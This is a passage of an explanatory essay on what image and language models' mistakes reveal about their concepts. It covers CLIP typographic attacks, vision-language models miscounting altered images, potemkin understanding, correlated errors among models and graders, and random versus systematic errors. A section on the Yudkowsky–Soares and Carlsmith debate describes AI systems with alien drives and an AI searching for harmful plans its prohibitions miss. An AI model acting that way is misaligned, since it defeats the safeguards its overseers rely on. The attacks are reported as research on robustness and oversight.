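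The CLIP results largely avoid a problem with ten-label classifiers, which have to assign static to one of their labels. The researchers measured how well an image matched one caption, without making CLIP choose between several. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", while the static in CLIP's sets scored at least 0.6. The set for a caption of random letters was about as large as those for meaningful captions.

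A network can classify cats well, and confuse them mainly with dogs, while also labeling a vast number of images of static as cats. Good accuracy and plausible mistakes are evidence that its concept overlaps with ours on the pictures people take, but not that it shares our concept, because a network that never labeled static as a cat could produce exactly the same confusion matrix.

### Whether the overlap is enough

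How much this matters depends on which inputs a system will receive, and the same question divides people who worry about more powerful AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems a tangle of alien drives. They say these drives would lead to good behaviour in training, but a superintelligent system that acted on them would create a world with almost nothing of value to people. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter.

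Carlsmith grants that adversarial images show image classifiers to be somewhat alien, but he thinks they are reliable enough for real use, including on unfamiliar pictures. By analogy, if a slightly alien concept of a cat is good enough for choosing a picture that contains a cat, a slightly alien concept of following instructions may be good enough for choosing an action that fits a common-sense reading of them. A system motivated by "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it elsewhere, would be dangerous only if the difference led to catastrophic behaviour in a situation the system actually faced.

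The evidence on classifiers gives this argument some support. The best recent models match or beat people even on unfamiliar distortions, although earlier networks could do very badly on clear photographs, such as those in ImageNet-A.

The main reply is that optimisation finds the cases where two concepts differ. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that a function that judges natural inputs correctly almost every time is not a safe guide for an enormous search through unnatural ones. As an invented example, suppose a program wrongly approves one plan in a million. Someone who checks a few hundred ordinary plans will probably never see an error, but a search through a billion plans will come across about a thousand. If the program rates some of those above every good plan, the search will pick a bad plan. CLIP's static is a small example, because a search for the image that best matches "a photo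 of a cat" could easily end in static that outscores every photo of a real cat.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible but not inevitable, since developers might be able to test a system at its final level of ability before giving it any chance to do serious harm.

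He also distinguishes recognising unfamiliar cats from producing the most cat-like image possible, and expects the second task to require a much closer match to the human concept. He thinks a safe AI should use its concept of honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest actions and choosing among the rest on other grounds, without trying to be as honest as possible.

A filter avoids the problem of maximising a flawed concept, but it can still be exploited. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system pursuing a long-term goal may look for harmful plans that its prohibitions fail to cover. Adversarial images suggest that such a search could succeed, because many of them fool classifiers that only have to sort pictures. Carlsmith's analogy is therefore most convincing when nothing is searching for inputs that the filter gets wrong. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with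 strange drives, and hopes that less capable systems can help researchers find an alternative.

Better training might also remove the differences. In 2018, Yudkowsky predicted that networks would keep "weird squiggles" in what they learned, which a powerful intelligence could find. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that training on adversarial images would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* finds some support for Christiano in work by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who altered photographs to fool networks trained this way. The alterations also changed people's answers, although the altered photographs differed from the originals by less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures. Random changes of the same size did not affect people's answers.

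The results from Salvatore and colleagues are less encouraging. The most robust network whose samples they show misclassified about 29% of test pictures when attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, even though it had only ten classes to tell apart.

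## Multimodal models and mistakes that come from text

CLIP's mistakes on ImageNet are slightly milder than those of ordinary classifiers, and its errors are among the most similar to people's. But because it learned from captions, a word written in the picture can determine its answer. Multimodal language models, which take images and reply in free text, can also make mistakes when facts they learned from text override what the picture shows. In both cases, a wrong answer can look sensible for reasons that have little to do with the object in the picture.

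### Choosing the best caption

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Training compares every image in a batch of N images with each of their N captions, and adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs match closely and the other N² − N pairs do not. CLIP trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, with no fixed list of classes.

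To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a text for each label, such as "a photo of a snake". CLIP then measures how well the image matches each text:

s_k = (v · t_k) / (‖v‖ ‖t_k‖)

Here v is the list of numbers for the image, t_k is the list for label text k, and s_k is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. CLIP multiplies each similarity by a constant, λ, and the softmax turns the results into probabilities. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

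Suppose λ is 100 and a photograph has similarities of 0.30 with "snake", 0.27 with "dog" and 0.20 with "teapot". The probabilities are then 95%, 5% and less than 0.01%. CLIP can therefore be nearly certain of an answer when its text fits the photograph only slightly better than the other candidates.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues taped a piece of paper labeled "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP had classified the bare apple correctly. With the label attached, it classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty and, Gizmodo reported, with more confidence than before. Apples and music players share a category only near the top of the WordNet tree, so by that measure the mistake is about as severe as possible.

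Goh and colleagues had expected something like this after studying individual units in CLIP's image network. One unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, to spiders, and to a picture of the word "spider". In an older image classifier, a unit that detects people responded to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings or text. The researchers compare CLIP's units with human neurons that respond to the actress Halle Berry whether the patient sees a photograph of her, a drawing of her or her written name.

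To measure how often written words change the answer, they printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, altering about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted a success when the target class became the top answer. For this test, they used a final layer trained on CLIP's image features instead of label texts. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives these success rates:

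| Text added to the photograph | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The second and third columns matter most for "meow" and the dollar signs. Neither names the target class, so CLIP cannot just be matching the spelling of a label. The unit that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. The word and the thing seem to share a representation with whatever else tends to be associated with them.

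CLIP's lower-ranked answers also changed. For an unaltered photograph of a Chihuahua, its top answers were all dog breeds. After the researchers added the word "pizza", it gave "pizza" 83.7%, "pretzel" 2%, "Chihuahua" 1.5% and "broccoli" 1.2%. Pretzels and broccoli are foods, like pizza, but the picture contained no food. Lower-ranked answers can therefore be related in meaning to the top answer even when the top answer comes from a printed word.

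Written words in images are a shortcut by the definition used for image classifiers. In the web pictures that CLIP trained on, visible words, such as those on shop signs or packages, presumably often matched the caption. Reading them would have helped CLIP pick the right caption, even though the word "pizza" on a sign does not make the sign a pizza.

Goh and colleagues hesitate to call these units concepts and consider them closer to topics, because a unit for Barack Obama also responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and one for morning responds to breakfast. Other work shows that CLIP doesn't merge words and things completely. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) separated information about written words from information about the objects they name, and used this to defend CLIP against misleading labels. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time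 Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) traces CLIP's response to written text to particular components of the image network and suppresses them. The apple example therefore shows that words and things are joined in the features that normally decide CLIP's answer, although CLIP still has information that could distinguish them.

The problem extends beyond CLIP and the apple example. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests such attacks on household robots, cites SCAM, a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

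### The labels on offer

In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah disputed the conclusion that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. CLIP had to complete a caption with a single ImageNet class, and no class describes an apple with a paper label on it, so "iPod" may have been the best match available. Shah later reported a demonstration in which better candidate captions greatly reduced such errors, and took this as evidence that CLIP distinguishes the apple from the paper.

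This is a good objection to reading too much into one answer. It does less to explain the success rates above, because those came from a layer trained on image features and did not depend on the wording of the labels. That layer also had to choose one class, but "Chihuahua" was available and was still the correct choice for a photograph of a Chihuahua with "pizza" printed on it.

CLIP's errors depend on the list of labels it chooses from. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) wrote "beetle" on an apple. The ImageNet list has no plain "beetle", and CLIP answered "bee". There was no insect in the picture, but someone who saw only the written word and the answer would think CLIP had confused two insects. When they wrote "bag" on a purse, CLIP still answered "purse", but when they wrote the name of a particular bag on the list, such as "sleeping bag", CLIP answered with that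 name. These are single examples, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

CLIP's developers found a more troubling case with photographs of faces. When the list of possible labels included crime-related and animal categories, CLIP put many children and teenagers in them. Adding the label "child" greatly reduced the number. Only the labels had changed, so a confusion matrix from the first list alone would have been a poor measure of what CLIP could distinguish.

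Wording matters because CLIP compares the image with the whole text. "Boxer", for example, can mean a dog or an athlete, so researchers often add context, as in "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet". In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) trained a prefix to place before each class name to reduce CLIP's errors caused by words in the picture.

Written words can also make correct answers misleading. Shah describes an experiment by Stanislav Fort, who added a handwritten label with the correct class to each CIFAR-10 test image, so that a picture of a deer carried the word "deer". CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. This perfect score is almost no evidence that CLIP can recognise a deer, because it could get the right answer by reading the label.

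### Five legs counted as four

Many multimodal language models combine an image network with a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. An adapter converts the image network's output into a form the language model can process along with a question. The language model has learned from that text that chickens have two legs before it receives any picture of a chicken.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested whether such knowledge overrides what the picture shows. They had one AI model list 100 well-known animals and another generate a side view of each, then add one leg. After checking the results by hand, they kept 91 animals: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They made each picture in three sizes, for 273 images in total.

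The questions were plainly worded. Two asked for a number ("How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal"), and a third asked for a yes or no answer (for example, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?"). Earlier tests had often included a false statement in the question, which made it hard to tell whether the question or the picture had misled the model.

All five models tested identified the subjects and counted correctly on a set of unaltered pictures. With an extra leg, their average accuracy was 2.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were never right, and GPT-4.1 did best at 9.5%. The researchers found similar failures with other altered images:

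| Images | What the researchers changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | one leg added | 2.1% |
| Game boards | one row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Car and shoe logos | a familiar element, such as the number of stripes | 6.1% |
| Flags | one star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | one piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
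| Optical illusions | in half the images, the usual answer made false | 50.9% |

The average over the seven rows is 17.05%, but this overstates how well the models did, because the illusion questions were yes-or-no and guessing would get half of them right. Without the illusions, the average is about 11%.

Vo and colleagues also measured the bias rate, the share of answers that were wrong but matched the familiar version. It averaged 75.7%, so these answers made up most of the errors. On yes-or-no questions about whether a subject was the normal version, the models were always right about originals but right about altered versions only 25.1% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

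If a model says that a five-legged puma in a picture has four legs, it may have miscounted by one or relied on its memory of what pumas usually look like. A model that miscounted would sometimes answer "six" or "three", while a model that relied on memory would almost always answer "four". If half of all miscounts produced a "four" (an invented figure), each such answer would favour memory over miscounting by about 2 to 1. The more often a model's wrong answers match what is typical of the subject, the stronger the evidence that the picture did not determine them.

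To answer "four", the model must usually have recognised the animal, or at least that it was a four-legged kind, and it has learned how many legs that kind normally has. The mistake can therefore count as evidence that the model has a concept of a puma, even though the model failed to report what was in the picture.

"How many legs does this animal have?" could be read as a question about pumas in general, especially if the extra leg looks like a fault in the image. "Count the legs of this animal" is harder to read that way, and telling the models to rely only on details in the image improved accuracy only slightly. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark, so it was possible to judge the pictures, although some people evidently found them difficult too.

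The image network seems to preserve information about the extra leg. A simple classifier trained on the output of such networks counted the legs correctly 95.3% of the time, so the count was available to the language model, at least in a form that a classifier trained for the task could use. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some of the questions, but accuracy fell again as reasoning grew longer still. Models trained specifically to count averaged 36%.

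Vo and colleagues got similarly poor results from GPT-5 and Grok-4. These models also date from 2025, so the percentages describe an earlier generation of models than those in use at the end of 2026. Later work on the problem includes *CounterCount* (2026), which examines how prior knowledge biases the counting of an object's parts.

### Two ideas of what is similar

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that many failures, including the miscounted legs, arise because image networks and language models represent the world differently, so the combined model has trouble translating between the two representations.

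One study compared pairs of photographs with their human-written captions. An image network gave two pictures of old city buildings a similarity of 0.96, but their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about a spire at night, had a similarity of only 0.44. Two pictures of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, while their captions had a similarity of 0.97. Across the dataset, the typical disagreement between an image network and a text model was about three times that between two text models. CLIP's image and text encoders disagreed almost as much, although CLIP was trained to align them.

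Text models and image networks also differed in how well they captured relations between concepts. The researchers collected pictures for 15,455 analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models placed the correct answer among their top ten in more than 75% of cases, and image networks did so in fewer than 45%, partly because a photograph cannot easily show what makes something a country.

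In a multimodal model, the image network may represent two things as similar while the language model represents them as different, or the reverse, which makes it harder to say which mistakes are plausible. WordNet distance measures similarity of meaning, so it would tend to rate the language model's errors as mild and the image network's errors as severe, whichever part had represented its input better.

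Gideoni and colleagues also produced a failure deliberately by leaving a concept out of the paired data used to connect an image network to a language model. The combined model failed to recognise the concept, although both parts represented it. Models built from better-matched parts had fewer of the known failures, but this is a correlation. The researchers also predict that larger models will not solve the problem by themselves, which is harder to establish than the mismatch they measured.

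### When the answer is free text

A model that answers in its own words has no fixed list of wrong labels, so there is no obvious chance rate to compare its mistakes with and no fixed set of columns for a confusion matrix.

Vague answers are also hard to score. If a model calls a garter snake "an animal", it is right, but it hasn't shown that it can tell a snake from a beetle. LCA distance would count this true answer as a worse mistake than the false answer "dog". The lowest category that contains both "garter snake" and "animal" is "animal" itself, so the distance is 8.6 bits, compared with 8.4 bits for "dog". A fairer method would first record whether an answer is true of the picture and then, separately, how specific it is.

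A person or a program also has to compare the wording. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI Models* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compares human descriptions of 200 images with those written by nine models released between 2017 and 2025. Half the images were ordinary photographs and half were film scenes with complex social behaviour. Twenty people described each image, and other people chose the best description as the standard. A language model then converted the descriptions into lists of numbers, and the researchers calculated how similar each model's list was to the standard's.

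These scores agreed with human raters better than the raters agreed with one another. But the check covered only three of the older models, whose descriptions were often poor, so it doesn't show that the scores capture finer differences between recent models. Descriptions with no identified error scored only 0.71 on average, because people can describe a scene correctly in many ways.

Wrong descriptions also get higher similarity scores when they are closer in meaning to the correct one. If the correct description is "a snake on a lawn", "a dog on a lawn" will probably score higher than "a teapot on a lawn". That may be reasonable for rating descriptions overall, but researchers who use a cutoff on the score to identify errors may accept some plausible mistakes as correct, leaving fewer to study.

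Murlidaran and Eckstein therefore sorted the errors by hand as well. For the recent models, they looked for descriptions that differed from people's and asked follow-up questions, such as whether there was an object in the hands of the person by the wall, and what it was. The answers separated four types of error:

- **Detection:** the model does not report the object even when asked about its location.
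- **Recognition:** the model reports something there but gives it the wrong name.
- **Hallucination:** the model mentions an object that is absent and that it has not confused with anything else in the picture.
- **Scene understanding:** the model names the object correctly when asked but had left it out of its description.

If a model describes "a dog on a lawn" when the picture shows a snake, the first three could all be involved. It may have missed the snake and invented a dog because lawns often have dogs on them, or it may have mistaken the snake for a dog. Only the second case tells us much about its concept of a snake. When describing a film scene, Google's Gemini called a lamp on the wall a second gun. That was a recognition error, although the first gun may have made "gun" a more likely guess.

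The five recent models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made very few errors of these four types. They scored about as well as the better human descriptions, even on 100 further images that had never been online. The older models did much worse on the film scenes. For example, a 2017 model mentioned a frisbee that wasn't there.

This is strong progress on natural scenes, and it doesn't contradict the leg-counting results. Ordinary film scenes generally show what usually happens, so memory and sight lead to the same description. The follow-up questions don't reliably separate the two either. A model that says a five-legged puma has four legs may well repeat the mistake when asked to look again, and the researchers would record a detection error even if its image network had registered the fifth leg.

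### Seeing or guessing

The simplest way to distinguish counting from recall is to ask the question without the picture. If a model answers "four" when asked without a picture how many legs a puma has, the same answer with an ordinary photograph adds no evidence that it counted. The models in the study by Vo and colleagues could therefore have scored perfectly on unaltered pictures by recognising the subject and recalling the number.

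A model that always gave the usual number of legs would score 100% on normal animals and 0% on animals edited to have an extra leg, while one that counted accurately would score 100% on both. The models' actual scores, 100% and 2.1%, are very close to the first pattern. If models got credit only for answering correctly on both an original picture and its altered version, they could not earn points from memory alone.

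Covering part of a picture tests whether a description depends on that part. Murlidaran and Eckstein hid about a third of each image in three positions and collected new descriptions from people and models. In a scene of people fleeing a burning town, one mask led both the human participant and Gemini to describe a woman looking to the right, without mentioning fire. Gemini's earlier mention of fire had evidently depended on the hidden part.

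The researchers masked parts of each image and compared which masks most changed people's descriptions with which most changed the models'. Recent models still sometimes relied on different parts of the image than people did, and this was the only kind of error that remained common. However, each comparison used only three mask positions, so one unusual description could greatly affect the result. A model may also describe an image correctly while relying on different parts of it than people do.

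Vo and colleagues removed the background instead, leaving only the animal or logo, or, in the abstract images, the part to be counted. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of familiar wrong answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. The background had evidently been prompting the models to give the usual number. But familiar wrong answers fell by about 41 percentage points while accuracy rose by only 21, so the models often still miscounted when they stopped giving the number from memory.

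## Language models and plausible wrong answers

A language model that receives no picture can answer only from the question and what it learned in training. Its plausible mistakes are weaker evidence of a learned concept than an image classifier's, because its training favours plausible text whether or not it has learned the concept.

### Trained to produce what fits

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Training minimises

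L = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns it given the earlier tokens. A sentence about something sliding under a shed may continue with "snake" or "lizard", but hardly ever with "teapot". The model therefore lowers L by dividing its probability among the words that fit.

Unlike ImageNet's labels, ordinary text contains a lot of information about which wrong answers are better than others. A model that understood snakes and a model that had learned only which words occur near "snake" would both be far more likely to answer "lizard" than "teapot" by mistake, so that mistake is almost no evidence of which kind of model made it.

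*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this account. Models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but they did not reliably judge definitions that had the right context. The paper attributes this to pretraining, which it says reinforces which words occur together rather than how their meanings relate. The researchers proposed this explanation after their results contradicted their original theory, so it still needs a separate test.

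### Falsehoods copied from people

The training text also contains people's mistakes, so a model can make a human-like error by repeating one. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are highly probable given a model's training text. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. But when it answered that 1,241 times 123 is 14,812 instead of 152,643, the error presumably came from failing to learn multiplication, since few people would have written that wrong product.

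TruthfulQA tests language models on 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person who had internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

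The team had discarded some draft questions because the largest GPT-3 model reliably answered them correctly, which biased the test against that model. But larger models also did worse in model families that the team had not used to choose the questions. Larger models did better on questions with the same form but no misconception behind them, so the form alone does not explain the trend.

The mirror answer is a problem for the shared-mistakes reading, on which an error suggests that a model has learned a concept only if people make it too. The largest model gave the most human answer, but that answer mainly shows that it had picked up a superstition. People pick up the superstition from other people too. In both cases, the mistake is better evidence of exposure to the superstition than of whether the person or model has learned what a mirror is.

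These scores describe models that are now more than five years old, and the test has changed since then. According to *DISCO* (2025), the test's creators removed outdated questions, leaving 791, and now recommend a choice between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one. Models have had years to learn from the published questions, and *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) notes that such tests rest on the assumption that they have not. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) addresses another problem, surface features that give away the answers in truthfulness tests. A current model that avoids the knuckle myth may therefore know more about medicine than the older models did, or may only have learned how to do well on the test.

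### Tests made for people

The kinds of mistakes a model can make also affect what its correct answers mean. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake every time, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to expose the misunderstanding.

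They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant string x, such as a poem or a definition, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every question in S correctly must therefore have the right concept. This does not follow for a language model, whose interpretation comes from a different set, F_l. If F_l contains a function that is right about everything in S and wrong elsewhere, a model can pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the story. Tests made for people are valid for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models misunderstand concepts in the ways people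 do. (It would be enough for every misunderstanding a model can have to be one that people can have too.)

The argument is valid, but it leaves open whether such failures are common. The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, treating a correct definition as the keystone. There were four tasks:

- **Define:** explain the concept, for example a Shakespearean sonnet.
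- **Classify:** decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- **Generate:** produce an instance that meets given constraints, such as a game in which only certain players have a dominant strategy.
- **Edit:** change or complete something so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table below shows how often they then failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the failure rates for classification so that random guessing would score 100%, but the table gives the undoubled rates.

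| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In the first example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of a poem's third line. The first line ended in "out", and the second and fourth ended in "frost" and "lost". GPT-4o chose "soft", but when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

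The researchers' claim that no human would give this combination of answers seems too strong. "Soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong pair of lines. A person in a hurry could make the same mistake and notice it when asked. Firestone argued similarly about vision that a system can perform badly without lacking the underlying competence.

### Replies and newer models

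A critical post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding. If so, a correct definition does not prove understanding even in people. The post also criticises the paper for lacking a human comparison, although its author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The paper doubled only its classification rates, but the post, which objects to the doubling, halves all three columns of results.

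Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the point about definitions. In another analysis, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed this harder test did only modestly better on ten further questions. Memorised definitions are therefore a less complete explanation, but the human scores are still missing.

They also tested whether models had a stable but wrong concept or contradicted themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether its output was an example. With the doubling again removed from the scores, models disagreed with themselves 11% of the time on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In a related test, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were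 brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then did not agree with its own answer.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar checks on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They corrected agreement for chance, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement averaged 0.89 for examples the models had produced as valid and 0.67 for examples they had produced as invalid. The average of the two is 0.78, and the earlier 11% disagreement rate also converts to 0.78 on this scale. The studies used different concepts and models, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the problem had gone away.

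Models had more trouble with some small changes. In one test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then solve it. GPT-5.2's agreement score was 0.13, with a standard error of 0.16, which is indistinguishable from chance. The score does not show whether the model failed at the rewriting or at the solving.

A model can evidently apply a concept the same way each time and still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared these consistency scores with errors that physicians had confirmed in models' answers to realistic medical cases. The more consistent models tended to reproduce more of the errors, even after allowing for their general accuracy.

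Researchers have also found gaps between stating and using knowledge in other studies. In *CORE* (2025), GPT-4o could usually recite a mathematical concept correctly after failing an exercise that depended on it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of questions that required applying them to behaviour. On a second benchmark, however, the gaps were at most 8.5 percentage points. The researchers also recovered part of the lost accuracy without a new model, which suggests that in some cases the model had the knowledge it needed but failed to use it.

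### Models that fail alike

Comparing models' mistakes is easier than deciding what any one mistake means. Error consistency (kappa) can be used for text as well, but it ignores which wrong answer each model gave. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that avoids this for multiple-choice questions. It also uses the probability a model gives to each option, instead of only its top choice. The observed agreement is

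c_obs = (1/N) Σ_x Σ_i p_1(o_i) p_2(o_i)

Here N is the number of questions x, and p_1(o_i) and p_2(o_i) are the probabilities that the two models give to option i. This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = p̄_1 p̄_2 + (1 − p̄_1)(1 − p̄_2) × (1/N) Σ_x 1/(n_x − 1)

where p̄_1 and p̄_2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n_x is the number of options in question x. The formula assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then has the same form as kappa:

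κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models always answer with full confidence, each get 60% of four-option questions right, and miss the same 40%. Their error consistency is 1 whichever wrong answers they choose. Their CAPA is 1 if they always choose the same wrong answer, 0.55 if their wrong answers match a third of the time, and 0.32 if their wrong answers never match.

Using probabilities also keeps CAPA from overstating disagreement when decisions are close. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ although they hardly disagree. But two identical models that always gave the correct option 60% and split the rest evenly among three wrong ones would have a CAPA of 0, because answers drawn at random from those probabilities would match no more often than chance predicts. CAPA can therefore rise when models become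 more confident, even if their preferences stay the same.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar errors on both sets of questions. They found the same trend with other measures of similarity, so the models' confidence is unlikely to fully explain it. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend.

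Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion by counting only the answers models chose. They looked at questions that both models in a pair had answered incorrectly:

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

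Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But accuracy was linked to agreement even after the researchers allowed for these factors.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because question writers usually try to make some wrong options tempting. Faulty answer keys could also add to the agreement, as faulty labels did on ImageNet. If the official answer is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right one and be marked as making the same mistake. Both problems make shared errors weaker evidence of a shared misunderstanding, although the similarity between the models' answers is still real.

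*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how 21 models describe abstract concepts with how people do. The models' descriptions correlated well with one another but very poorly with people's. The models mentioned internal states too rarely, and larger models did no better. These results are some evidence for the difference between F_h and F_l that the argument about exams depends on. However, the same models showed a reasonable understanding of the categories when asked to rate them.

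Shared errors also affect automatic grading. Goel and colleagues found that models grading free-text answers without an answer key gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A grading model may therefore mark a plausible wrong answer as correct because it would have made the same mistake.

### Mistakes that students make

A more direct test of human likeness compares models with people on the same questions. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) collected 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The students were right 60.5% of the time on average. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

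When a model was wrong, it often chose the wrong answer most popular with students. The smallest model did so 51.6% of the time and the larger ones up to about 59%, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. The probabilities that models gave to the wrong options correlated with students' choices at about 0.28 to 0.37. The correlation fell to between 0.13 and 0.18 when models rated the text of each option without seeing the alternatives, so some of the similarity seems to depend on comparing the options.

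The smallest model's result matters most for judging whether models learn concepts. It got 1,781 of the 3,202 questions wrong, so it had a much weaker grasp of the subject than the students, yet 51.6% of its errors were the wrong answers students chose most often. If we take that as the rate for a model that mostly doesn't understand the subject, and 59% as the rate for one that does, each student-like mistake favours understanding by only about 1.14 to 1. The true ratio may differ, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are on different questions. But a model clearly doesn't need to understand much of a subject to choose the same wrong answers as students.

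The models' training data probably included many textbooks and discussions in which people made these mistakes. Question writers may also have put words from the question into the tempting options. Either would lead the models to make the same errors as students without reasoning like them, and the study did not separate the two.

### Asking the same question many times

A standard image classifier returns the same label each time it receives the same picture. Language models usually draw their answers partly at random, so one wrong answer may be a slip that would disappear on a second attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore split errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

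error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

The researchers usually drew at least 30 answers to each question. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. An incoherence of 0 means that every error is systematic.

The calculation is simplest with squared error, one of three versions they tried. A model that always chose the same wrong option would have a bias² of 2 and a variance of 0, so its incoherence would be 0. A model that chose the right option 70% of the time and each of three wrong options 10% of the time would have a bias² of 0.12 and a variance of 0.48, so its incoherence would be 0.8. A single mistake by the second model might look as plausible as one by the first, but it would reveal much less about what the model had learned.

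Across science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety tests, errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when the team compared long and short attempts at the same question, errors were still more random in the longer ones, although accuracy was similar. Larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025.

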